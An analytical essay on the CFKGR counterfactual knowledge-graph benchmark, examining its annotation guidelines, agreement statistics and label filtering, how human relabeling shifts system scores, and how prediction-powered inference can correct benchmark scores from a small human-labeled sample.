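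The two conditions of a rule may also need separate verdicts. For the rule that spouses share a citizenship, people can be asked to suppose a different marriage (if Julio Iglesias were married to Rachel Weisz, would he be British?) or a different citizenship (if a married woman were a citizen of Japan, would her husband be one too?). They might accept one kind of conclusion much more often than the other. With five conclusions of each kind, even accepting all five is compatible with a true acceptance rate of 57%.

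Zellinger and colleagues left 11 of the 16 items for each supposition out of the relabeling, all of them negative examples. They justify this by saying that these labels rest on the closed-world assumption, which is standard in the field. That is a reason to check the labels, since people can judge whether the assumption holds. The omitted labels may well be wrong more often than those of the swapped relations, 13% of which failed. Most of the omitted items replace the subject or object with an entity that already occurs with the same relation, so they are more likely to be sensible. Near and far facts made up 60% of the items people judged, and nearly all of those labels held. Some of that effort would have been better spent on the omitted negatives.

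### What to ask and which answers to allow

The CFKGR guidelines tell annotators to choose "likely" if a statement is likely to hold given the supposition, the context and their knowledge of the world. But the question on the screen uses the word "plausible", which is a weaker requirement. It is plausible that Iglesias would become British after marrying Weisz, but many people would hesitate to call it likely. An annotator who went by the question would therefore accept more conclusions than one who went by the answer options.

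The guidelines may also have encouraged people to agree with the rules. Their first example is the Paris case, which applies the continent rule and gives "likely" as the answer. The second is an unaffected fact about the United Kingdom. The third is the absurd statement that Paris is the unmarried partner of Asia, with the expected answer "unlikely". None of the three shows a conclusion that follows from a rule but should be rejected. The context also always supplies the other fact the rule needs, so the rule is easy to spot even for someone who would never have thought of it.

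Other features of the task had the opposite effect. Zellinger and colleagues acknowledge that relations are hard to put into natural words, and that people struggle with unfamiliar situations like Meg White joining Girls Aloud. The researchers added up to three types after each name to help, but people can't work out where *Encino Man* takes place from being told it is a film. This confusion would produce "unsure" and "unlikely" votes that are weak evidence about the rule. The 58% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what people would conclude with clear wording and neutral instructions.

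People judge rules differently when the question is stricter. In *SherLIiC*, Schmitt and Schütze (2019) asked crowd workers whether the conclusions of mined rules about verbs were "certain" to be true. They also put both halves of each rule in the present tense, so that the conclusion had to hold at the same time as the condition. Workers would reject the film rule under this wording, along with the rules about founders and spouses. "Certain" suits a benchmark that tests what follows from the given facts, while "likely" suits one that tests what people would conclude.

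CFKGR's third answer option, "unsure/too little information", covers two different situations. An annotator might choose it because they have never heard of Girls Aloud, or because they know the band well and think that Meg's membership doesn't settle whether Jack would join. In the first case, the item needs a better-informed annotator, but in the second, the answer is evidence against the rule. The 27 conclusions labeled "unsure" would have been much easier to interpret if annotators had been given separate options for "I don't know enough about this" and "the facts don't settle it".

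In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) built BIMR, a benchmark for scoring how reasonable an inference is. They had annotators choose between "reasonable", "partially reasonable" and "unreasonable", because labels were less accurate with two or four options. "Partially reasonable" describes how strong the inference is, not what the annotator knows. It would fit the founder rule, whose premise is a fair but unreliable reason for its conclusion.

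### Who judges

CFKGR's twelve volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree. The three researchers among them knew how the items were made and which label to expect. That knowledge might have made them more willing to accept the rules' conclusions, or more likely to look hard for faults. Comparing their votes with those of the other nine would show whether it mattered.

The work was also divided very unevenly, with one person judging 20 items and another judging 1,020, two-thirds of the total. If the busiest annotator was unusually strict or lenient, that would have affected many of the close votes. Zellinger and colleagues also added explanations to the guidelines during the work at the annotators' request, so annotators had less guidance for the earliest judgments.

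Crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers but need more supervision. Schmitt and Schütze required workers to have a good record on earlier jobs and to pass a test. They then removed anyone who agreed with the majority less than 80% of the time and collected new judgments until each rule had at least five. In the final data, workers were unanimous on 53% of the rules, and no rule had more than two dissenting votes.

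Excluding workers who often disagree removes careless people, but it can also remove careful people who hold a minority view. Measured agreement rises in either case. To avoid losing the careful ones, a benchmark builder can mix in control items with obvious answers, such as the one about Paris and its unmarried partner, and exclude only workers who fail those.

Annotators also need access to the relevant facts. InferWiki's annotators could look things up, but the CFKGR guidelines mention only the annotator's own knowledge. Looking up Girls Aloud takes a few seconds and would have turned some guesses into informed judgments.

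### How much the annotators agreed

Zellinger and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.653. This statistic compares how often annotators disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of pairs of judgments on the same item that differ. The expected disagreement is the same share for pairs drawn from all the judgments, regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agreed no more than they would by chance.

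The individual votes in CFKGR have an alpha of 0.653, which counts as substantial agreement on a widely used scale. If those votes were spread across the three answers in the same proportions as the majority labels, two random votes would differ about 39% of the time, and an alpha of 0.653 would mean that two people judging the same item differed about 14% of the time.

However, this alpha covers all four types of item together, and the easy types raise it. Nearly everyone says "likely" to the far facts and most people say "unlikely" to the swapped relations, so the annotators agree much more than chance would predict. Alpha for the conclusions alone could be lower. To take invented numbers, if two people differed on 35% of the conclusions and the votes were 60% "likely", 25% "unlikely" and 15% "unsure", alpha would be only 0.37. Agreement also seems weaker on conclusions because they account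 for 41 of the 68 ties and 27 of the 32 "unsure" majorities. A separate alpha for each type of item would be easy to report and much more informative.

### How to combine the votes

The same votes can make the rules look mediocre or fairly good:

| Which conclusions count | Conclusions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 306 | 178 | 58% |
| Those with a majority for "likely" or "unlikely" | 238 | 178 | 75% |
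| Those in the published evaluation set | 181 | 148 | 82% |

The 58% is how often the expected label matches what people conclude. The 75% is how often it matches when people reach a definite view. That figure is reasonable to report as long as readers also learn that more than a fifth of the conclusions had no definite majority. The 82% is harder to interpret.

The set of 181 items covers only the 26 test rules, which supplied 256 of the 306 conclusions. Zellinger and colleagues then dropped every item on which most people were unsure or fewer than three annotators agreed. The remaining set contains 83% of the conclusions that people accepted but only 55% of those they rejected.

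Part of this imbalance could come from the five rules used for tuning, if people rejected an unusual number of their conclusions. If those rules were typical, they would account for about 29 of the 30 missing accepted conclusions and 10 of the 27 missing rejected ones. The filter would then have removed the other 17 rejected conclusions and one accepted conclusion. This rough estimate suggests that the filter made the rules look better.

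Whether an item meets the three-vote requirement also depends on how many annotators voted on it. With three possible answers and five or six annotators, any answer that wins outright has at least three votes. With four annotators, an answer can win with only two votes if the other two are split, and the filter removes such items even though a fifth vote for the winning answer would have kept them. Giving every item the same number of annotators would avoid this.

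Among the items from the test rules, the filter dropped 29% of the conclusions, 11% of the swapped relations, 3% of the near facts and less than 1% of the far facts. The share was largest where the expected labels were most doubtful. Removing unclear items makes sense if every item needs a single right answer, but a benchmark shouldn't label a conclusion "likely" with full confidence when people split evenly on it, and dropping the item hides that problem. A builder could instead publish the share of votes for each answer and compare it with a model's confidence.

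### Judging whole rules

Asking people about each rule once and applying the answer to all its conclusions would be much cheaper. Schmitt and Schütze did this in *SherLIiC*. They extracted relations between named entities from web text and formed about 960,000 candidate rules. For the condition that location B is annexing location A, workers judged three possible conclusions: that B is taking control of A, that B is taking A, and that B is bordered by A. They saw a few examples of each location, such as Russia and Indonesia for B, and Cuba and Crimea for A.

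Schmitt and Schütze randomly sampled 5,267 candidates and obtained usable judgments on 3,985. Workers accepted 33% of these, even though every candidate had a lift (confidence divided by the base rate) of at least 1,000. The candidates had also passed a test that removed rules whose high scores depended on a few frequent entities. The strict question explains some of the rejections, but the result also shows that a high lift is weak evidence that a conclusion follows.

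BIMR combines judgments of rules and items. Lv and colleagues studied systems that answer a question by following a path through a graph, and asked whether the paths were good reasons for the answers. One system correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path went through Los Angeles, and a city doesn't determine how someone dies. To score such paths, they had people judge up to ten real examples of each rule and averaged the results. In total, they covered 15,458 rules with 102,694 examples.

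The rule that a film producer's spouse is in the cast scored 0, although all three of its examples led to true facts. The rule that people play the instrument their occupation uses scored much better, but unevenly. The example that Sheryl Crow plays the guitar because she is a guitarist scored 1, while the same inference about Carly Simon scored 0.5. The difference could be noise, or the annotators may have thought of Simon as a pianist or singer.

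Lv and colleagues then checked whether a rule's average could replace judgments of individual paths. They sampled 300 paths from each of 14 systems and variants and had people judge them directly. Scores based on the human ratings of rules differed from the direct scores by 1.8 points on average. When the researchers used the miners' confidence instead, the average difference was between 11.8 and 18.5 points, which is strong evidence against substituting confidence for human judgment. For MINERVA, a system that learns to walk through a graph, the direct score was 25.3, while the human ratings of rules gave 19.8 and AnyBURL's confidence gave 5.4.

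It is weaker evidence that one judgment per rule is enough to label a benchmark. A system's score averages hundreds of paths, so errors on individual paths can cancel out, but errors in labels don't. If people accept 70% of a rule's conclusions and the builder labels all of them "likely", 30% of the labels are wrong. Rule-level labels are therefore safe only for rules whose conclusions people nearly always accept or nearly always reject. BIMR's paths also lead only to true facts, so its ratings don't show how people judge a rule's false conclusions.

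Doing both would make sense for a set as small as CFKGR's. People could first read all 31 rules and remove those that give no real reason for their conclusions, such as the film rule. They could then judge many individual conclusions of the rules that are sometimes right, such as the rule about spouses and citizenship. They would find cases like Jack White and the girl group only in this second step, because the rule itself doesn't mention girl groups.

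### Mistakes and real disagreement

When three people vote "likely" and two vote "unlikely", the two may have misread the question, or both answers may be reasonable. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to tell these apart. They used 500 items from natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it, or does neither:

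1. Four annotators labeled each item and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they gave. They could give more than one label.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense.
3. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason.

According to one text, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint. The statement paired with it is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the text implies the statement, apparently after misreading the price, and later rejected the reason for that answer. Two others had answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and they stood by it.

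At least one label turned out to be an error on 37.6% of the items. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 for the labels that annotators still accepted when they checked their own. It rose to 0.69 for labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. Some of this rise was to be expected, because discarding labels that people reject tends to leave labels they agree on. Annotators may also have changed their minds because an argument persuaded them, rather than because they had made a mistake. The items still had an average of 1.5 labels each after the self-check, so much of the disagreement was real. The error rate would probably be lower on ordinary items, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew these 500 from a dataset of items that annotators had already disagreed on.

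The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. At the same pace, CFKGR's 306 conclusions would take about 25 hours per person. For the Iglesias item, the reasons would show whether people who chose "likely" expected him to apply for citizenship or had just followed the pattern in the guidelines.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate where disagreement comes from. They distinguish four sources: difficult items, lasting differences between annotators, momentary lapses, and how well two particular annotators understand each other. They argue that a single consensus label is defensible when item difficulty is the main source, but recommend keeping the individual labels or the distribution of votes when lasting differences between annotators are.

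They conclude that the *VariErr* data are closer to the second case. In their model of whether one annotator accepts another's reason, the standard deviation was 1.08 for the judges' strictness, 0.97 for items, and 0.48 for particular pairs of annotators. The first two numbers are close, though, and with only four annotators, one unusually strict person could account for the gap. In a second model, which predicts when people reject their own labels, annotators differed far more than items did (1.19 against 0.05), but that might only mean that some people are more willing than others to admit a mistake.

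CFKGR's annotators labeled each item once, so nobody can tell their slips from their settled views. If the same people relabeled even 50 of the conclusions a month later, their answers would give a rough idea of how many "unlikely" votes were slips.

### Language models as annotators

Two rounds of human labeling are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models for part of it. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) repeated the *VariErr* procedure with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model wrote reasons for every possible label and then scored its own reasons. The models produced reasons for all three labels on nearly every item, whereas people had given reasons for an average of 1.76 labels. The scoring step is therefore essential, because a model's ability to justify a label is almost no evidence that the label is right.

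The models were poor at finding the errors that people had admitted. Zuo and colleagues ranked the labels from most to least suspicious and measured average precision, which is high when the real errors are near the top. The best setup scored 26.8, compared with 14.7 for a random order. In the original study, GPT-4 had scored 31.3, and a ranking based on the other annotators' votes had scored 46.5.

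But the models' judgments did help with training. Zuo and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the opinions of 100 crowd workers. With all the original labels, one classifier had an F1 score of 62%. Removing the labels that the language models had flagged raised this to as much as 68%, while removing the labels that experts had rejected after giving them lowered it to 61%. A label that one expert withdrew may still be one that many crowd workers would choose, and removing it makes the crowd harder to predict, so these scores don't mean that the models were better at spotting mistakes. Removing the flagged labels did, however, make the classifiers' estimates of how the crowd's votes were divided slightly worse in nearly every case.

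Before handing the labeling over to a model, a builder can test whether it does as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this and found that models could sometimes replace people. It works only if the same people label every item, which was not the case for CFKGR. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test has four steps:

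1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repetition allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's label.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%.

With an alpha of 0.653, the disagreement is 0.347, so replacing one label in three could lower alpha to about 0.618 at most.

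Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the combinations tested with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt, although picking the best of several prompts gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others, so success on other datasets is weak evidence that a model could label CFKGR. About 100 items are often enough for the test, and CFKGR already has 306 conclusions with at least four votes each.

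The test should use only those conclusions, because on all 1,530 items a model might pass mainly by doing as well as people on the easy far facts. The human labels also need to be sound, since Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that people and models share. If people and the model are both given guidelines whose only example of a rule's conclusion is one to accept, both may lean toward "likely", and the model could pass because of that shared bias.

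With better guidelines, a model that passed could label the other 968 conclusions in CFKGR's test set, which no person has judged. People would then check every conclusion where the model's label differed from the expected one, and a random sample of those where the labels matched. The builder should choose a model that won't be evaluated on the benchmark, because being scored against its own labels would give it an advantage.

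## Comparing scores under expected and human labels

When people reject a conclusion that a rule had labeled "likely", systems that accepted it lose a point and systems that rejected it gain one. Zellinger and colleagues scored six systems against both the expected and the human labels on the 1,159 CFKGR items with a clear human label. On what they call changed facts, the accuracy of all five embeddings fell under the human labels, while that of GPT-3.5 rose slightly. But the two changed-fact scores cover different items. When the same items are used for both, two of the five embeddings show small gains and the other three show smaller drops.

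### The published scores

Before testing the embedding models on each supposition, Zellinger and colleagues trained a copy of each model on the supposed fact, usually together with some random facts from the graph, and stopped as soon as the copy classified the supposed fact as true. They gave GPT-3.5 the supposition, the context and the statement in words, with instructions similar to the annotators'. It had to answer "likely" or "unlikely", whereas the annotators could also choose "unsure".

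The table shows accuracy on changed facts. The first two columns of scores are published, and the last is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

| System | Expected labels, 181 conclusions | Human labels, as published | Human labels, same 181 conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| TuckER | 43.4% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| ComplEx | 37.4% | 29.9% | 36.1% |
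| RESCAL | 25.1% | 16.3% | 21.4% |
| TransE | 23.4% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| ConvE | 16.7% | 12.4% | 18.6% |

These scores are dated. The paper appeared in March 2024, its language model was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and nobody seems to have rerun CFKGR with a newer one. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) cites the benchmark only as earlier work on adding hypothetical facts to a graph. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* tests newer models on similar inferences, but uses its own items.

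The overall F1 scores changed much less, falling by 0.6 to 1.9 points for all six systems, and the ranking stayed the same. The choice of items had a far larger effect. TuckER's F1 under expected labels was 66.1 on the whole test set but 92.8 on the part that people relabeled, which leaves out most of the negative examples.

GPT-3.5 came first on changed facts but last on F1, because it rejected 188 of the 255 far facts. When the supposition was that Joe Frazier died in Moscow, it labeled the statement that E-40 is an actor "unlikely", with the explanation that the prompt didn't mention E-40's occupation. Zellinger and colleagues think their prompt may be partly responsible.

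### Different items in the two columns

Zellinger and colleagues count a fact as changed if its label under the supposition differs from its status in the original graph. With expected labels, the changed facts are the 181 conclusions, since the graph contained none of them and the rules label them all "likely". With human labels, there are 176 changed facts of three kinds:

- 148 conclusions that people accepted
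- 14 near facts that people no longer considered likely under the supposition
- 14 statements with a swapped relation that people accepted, although the construction procedure had labeled them false

This list omits the 33 conclusions that people rejected, although these are the items on which the rules and the annotators disagree most clearly. They count as unchanged because the graph lacked them before the supposition and people rejected them after it. A system's answers on these items therefore do not affect its published accuracy on changed facts under human labels. The answers affect only the F1 score for unchanged facts, which pools these items with 950 others.

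The 28 newly included items were also very hard for the embeddings. RESCAL and TuckER accepted all 14 outdated facts, and no embedding accepted more than three of the 14 swapped relations on average. TuckER got only two of the 28 right, which is why its published score is 34.6% rather than about 40%. Of its 8.9-point drop, 3.6 points come from relabelling the same conclusions and 5.2 from changing the items (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

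On the same conclusions, GPT-3.5's lead over TuckER grows from 9.6 points under expected labels to 18.2 under human labels. RESCAL and TransE swap ranks, but their scores are close under both sets of labels.

### When new labels lower a score

Three quantities determine how a system's accuracy on the conclusions changes. Let q be the share of conclusions that people accept, a the share of those that the system accepts, and b the share of the rejected conclusions that the system accepts. The expected label is always "likely", so under expected labels the system is right whenever it accepts a conclusion:

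accuracy under expected labels = qa + (1 − q)b

Under human labels, it is right about the rejected conclusions when it rejects them too:

accuracy under human labels = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change:

change = (1 − q)(1 − 2b)

The score falls only if b is more than one half, that is, if the system accepts more than half of the conclusions that people reject. For TuckER, q is 148 ÷ 181 = 0.818 and b is 0.60. The change is therefore 0.182 × (−0.20) = −0.036, which is the 3.6-point drop found above. For GPT-3.5, b is 0.36, and the formula gives a gain of 5.0 points.

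The quantity a has dropped out, so the change doesn't depend on how a system treats the conclusions that people accept. A system that answered "unlikely" to everything would go from 0% to 18%, the largest gain possible here, though it can't tell good conclusions from bad ones. A rise under human labels is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons like people. ConvE's score rose by 1.9 points mainly because it rejects most conclusions of every kind. The rule-only baseline, which accepts every conclusion, lost 18 points.

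The same reasoning applies to any benchmark with two possible labels. If people change a share d of the labels, and the system had agreed with the old label on a share b of those items, its accuracy changes by d(1 − 2b). When b is close to one half, many labels can be wrong without changing the score much.

Something similar can happen when there are more than two labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier classifier had failed to identify. Of the images from the original ImageNet collection, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. But scoring models against the classes that people found in those images changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. Guo's recommendation that developers report accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure is good advice,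 but two similar figures don't prove that the original labels were sound.

### Which conclusions the systems accepted

The change in score depends only on b, so an evaluator should also compare b with a. The next table shows this comparison, again using the paper's counts.

| System | Accepted, of the 33 conclusions people rejected | Accepted, of the 148 conclusions people accepted | Difference in points |
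|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 57% | +20 |
| TuckER | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| ComplEx | 53% | 34% | −20 |
| TransE | 48% | 18% | −31 |
| ConvE | 45% | 10% | −34 |
| RESCAL | 60% | 17% | −43 |

All five embeddings accepted a larger share of the bad conclusions than of the good ones. Zellinger and colleagues conclude that the embeddings can't reliably spot false conclusions that follow patterns in the graph. These rates suggest that the embeddings did worse than random guessing, which would accept both kinds equally often.

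A likely explanation is that the embeddings respond to how familiar a conclusion looks and only weakly to the supposition. Before any extra training, RESCAL already accepted 21.6% of the 181 conclusions, compared with 25.1% afterwards. TransE went from 21.6% to 23.4%, and ConvE from 14.9% to 16.7%. These three models would probably have accepted most of the same conclusions without the supposition. The supposition affected TuckER and ComplEx much more, with TuckER going from 13.8% to 43.4% and ComplEx from 9.9% to 37.4%. These two also lean the wrong way by less than the others.

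Differences between rules could contribute too. On the ordinary facts from CoDEx-M, the embeddings accepted all the conclusions of the film rule but few of those of the continent rule. People presumably do the opposite, rejecting a new setting for *Encino Man* but accepting that Paris would be in Asia. An embedding could therefore favor the conclusions people reject overall, even if it ranked the conclusions within each rule as people do. Checking this would require comparing accepted and rejected conclusions of the same rule, which the paper's totals don't allow.

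These results depend on only 33 rejected conclusions. If the items were independent, each difference in the table would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The differences for RESCAL, ConvE and TransE are well outside that margin, but those for TuckER, ComplEx and GPT-3.5 are barely outside it. The true margins are wider because several items come from the same rule. The five embedding models were also trained on the same graph, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

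The changes in score are even less certain. GPT-3.5 gained 5 points because it rejected 21 of the 33 conclusions and accepted 12. Deciding each one by coin toss would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

### Correcting a large benchmark with a small sample

An evaluator can't usually afford to have people label a whole benchmark again. But a small random sample is enough to estimate what a system's score would be under human labels. Suppose that a system gets 80% of 10,000 items right under the expected labels:

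1. The evaluator draws 400 of the items at random, and people label them again.
2. The evaluator marks the system's 400 answers under both sets of labels. Suppose that 40 answers turn from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right.
3. The net change is 16 − 40 = −24 answers out of 400, or −6 points.
4. The evaluator adds this change to the score on all 10,000 items, which gives 80% − 6% = 74%.

The system never has to answer anything new, and the same 400 human labels can correct the score of any other system.

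In this example, people changed 56 of the 400 labels, or 14%. The system had agreed with the old label on 40 of those 56, or 71%. The earlier formula then gives 0.14 × (1 − 2 × 0.714) = −0.06, the same 6-point difference.

To find the margin of error, the evaluator gives each of the 400 answers a value of −1 if it turned from right to wrong, +1 if it turned from wrong to right, and 0 if it stayed the same. The variance of these values is 56 ÷ 400 − 0.06² = 0.136. The variance of right and wrong answers under the expected labels is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 95% margin of error is then

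1.96 × √(0.136 ÷ 400 + 0.16 ÷ 10,000) = 0.037

or 3.7 points either way, so the corrected score is between about 70% and 78%. The second term under the root treats the 10,000 items as a sample of all the items that the same procedure could have produced. If the evaluator cares only about these 10,000, that term disappears, and the margin shrinks to 3.5 points once the calculation allows for the 4% of items that people have already checked.

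With the 400 human labels alone, the evaluator would also get an estimate of about 74%, but with a margin of 4.3 points. To reduce that margin to 3.7 points, people would have to label about 540 items. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such evaluations, calls this number the effective sample size. In this example, the expected labels reduce the margin as much as about 140 more human labels would.

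The saving is modest because 14% of the expected labels were wrong. Suppose people had changed only eight of the 400 labels, so that six answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The estimate would be 79%, with a margin of about 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 points for the human labels alone. The method is most useful when the expected labels are nearly all correct, so the gain would be small for CFKGR's conclusions, whose labels are often wrong.

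### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians call this method the difference estimator. They use it when they have a rough measurement for every member of a population and an accurate one for a sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought it to machine learning under that name, with a model's predictions as the rough measurement. In the example above, the rough measurement is whether an answer is right under the expected label.

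Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator for an average is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to work published in 1976 and argues that users of the newer name have overlooked useful results about how to choose samples. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) notes that causal inference researchers developed the same idea independently in the 1990s. The method in the 2023 paper goes beyond the difference estimator because it also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

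Poor expected labels widen the margin but cause no systematic error in the estimate, however poor they are. If they are bad enough, the margin can be wider than with the human labels alone, but a later version of the method, PPI++, prevents this by giving less weight to the score under the expected labels. In the example, if the system also got 80% of the 400 sampled items right under the expected labels, the best weight would be about two thirds. The estimate would still be 74%, and the margin would fall from 3.7 to about 3.4 points.

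### Drawing the sample

The correction is valid only if the 400 items represent the other 9,600, and the safest way to ensure this is to draw them at random. Wrong labels are easier to find among the items that systems get wrong, but having people check only those items could greatly exaggerate the share of wrong labels in the whole set. In Guo's results, about 11% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, but the figure is 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

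Random sampling can give items different chances of being chosen. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) divides each sampled item's correction by that item's probability of being sampled. If people check one in ten of the film rule's conclusions and one in fifty of the language rule's, each correction for the film rule counts ten times and each correction for the language rule counts fifty times.

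Fogliato and colleagues also tested dividing images into groups before sampling them to evaluate image classifiers. Grouping the images by how likely the model was to be right cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on one dataset and fivefold on another, but did not reduce it on a third. Once the images were grouped well, adding the difference estimator had little further effect.

The number of items checked from each group also matters. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking only 200 of them. Taking the same number from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, while sampling in proportion to group size gave 2.5. The model's accuracy on the test was 80.5%, so by a standard formula a plain random sample of 200 would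 have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Taking equal numbers was therefore worse than not grouping at all, because most of the labels went to small groups that hardly affect the overall accuracy.

CFKGR's annotators also judged about the same number of conclusions from each rule. This does little harm to the estimate of the overall score, because most of CFKGR's rules supply similar numbers of items. But most of the 551 facts from CoDEx-M come from one rule, so judging equal numbers from each rule would give a poor estimate of the overall score. Equal numbers would still be better for an evaluator who wants a separate score for each rule.

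### What the human labels can correct in CFKGR

The published human labels can correct only part of CFKGR's scores. They can't correct the F1 score on the full test set, because people judged none of the negative examples in which the program had replaced a subject or an object. Weighting the judged examples can't make up for this, since the missing ones had no chance of being sampled.

TuckER accepted 43.7% of the 1,224 conclusions in the full test set, and GPT-3.5 accepted 52.1%. Adding each model's change in score from expected to human labels on the 181 relabeled conclusions gives rough corrected scores of about 40% for TuckER and 57% for GPT-3.5, each with a margin of about 6 points. The correction assumes a random sample, but the 181 are not one, because Zellinger and colleagues started with 256 human-judged conclusions from the test rules and dropped 75 that lacked a clear verdict.

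An evaluator could count the 75 dropped conclusions as "not likely" because people had not clearly accepted them. The published tables don't include TuckER's answers on these items. If it accepted all 75, its score on the 256 conclusions would be 32 points lower than under the expected labels, and if it rejected all 75, its score would be 27 points higher. Choi and colleagues give general bounds of this kind for partly checked results. The true change is probably much smaller, but the range shows that the decision to drop unclear items can matter more than sampling error.

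Suppose the 400 human labels in the earlier example reveal a bad rule, and the builder removes it. Measuring the remaining errors on the same 400 items would probably make the benchmark look better than it is, because the builder chose the change to suit those items. The builder can avoid this by drawing a new sample, or by using half of the labels to choose the rules and the other half to correct the scores.

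The evaluator should also fix the sample size in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* notes that an ordinary margin of error is valid only if the sample size was chosen beforehand. Someone who checks the result after every batch of labels and stops when it looks good needs a wider kind of interval, called a confidence sequence. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for choosing the size. In the first example, reducing the margin to 2 points for the 10,000 items would take about 1,160 human labels.

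### Comparing two systems

Wrong labels can change which system looks better. Suppose a second system gets 78% of the 10,000 items right under the expected labels, 2 points less than the first. On the 56 items whose labels people changed, it agreed with the old label 24 times and the new label 32 times. Its corrected score is 78% + (32 − 24) ÷ 400 = 80%, which puts it 6 points ahead of the first.

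Each system needs its own correction for this to work. Mozer shows that applying the same correction to two groups leaves the comparison biased, however many labels are collected, because the correction cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. On CFKGR, a shared correction would leave GPT-3.5's lead over TuckER at 9.6 points, but the lead is 18.2 points under human labels on the same conclusions.

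*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts the method to comparing machine translation systems. Every translation gets an automatic quality score, and people judge a sample. The share of human judgments saved is approximately the squared correlation between the difference in the systems' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. If that correlation is 0.63, an evaluator needs about 40% fewer human judgments for the same precision. Gao and colleagues also found that having people judge both systems on the same sentences was generally more efficient than using different sentences for each system. CFKGR's human labels already have this advantage, since every system answered the same items.

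### Replacing the rule with a language model

A language model's verdict could replace the expected label, but it would need the same kind of correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge which of two models gave better answers. When the judge had a substantial bias, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

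Another kind of correction uses the judge's two error rates. Suppose that a judge accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. If it accepts a share r of all answers, the system's true accuracy is

(r − f) ÷ (s − f)

For example, if a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 45% of wrong ones and 85% of all answers, the implied true accuracy is (0.85 − 0.45) ÷ (0.95 − 0.45) = 80%. People have to check some answers to estimate the first two rates, and errors in those estimates affect the result more when the two rates are close. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that with a sufficiently accurate judge, this method can still be more precise than human labels alone.

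Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, and the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right just as often without finding any errors.

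*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can become unstable when people have checked only a few answers. It also warns that a checked sample unlike the rest of the test can introduce a bias that the paper's proposed diagnostics would not detect. CFKGR has only 33 rejected conclusions, so it could give only a rough estimate of how often a judge accepts bad ones.
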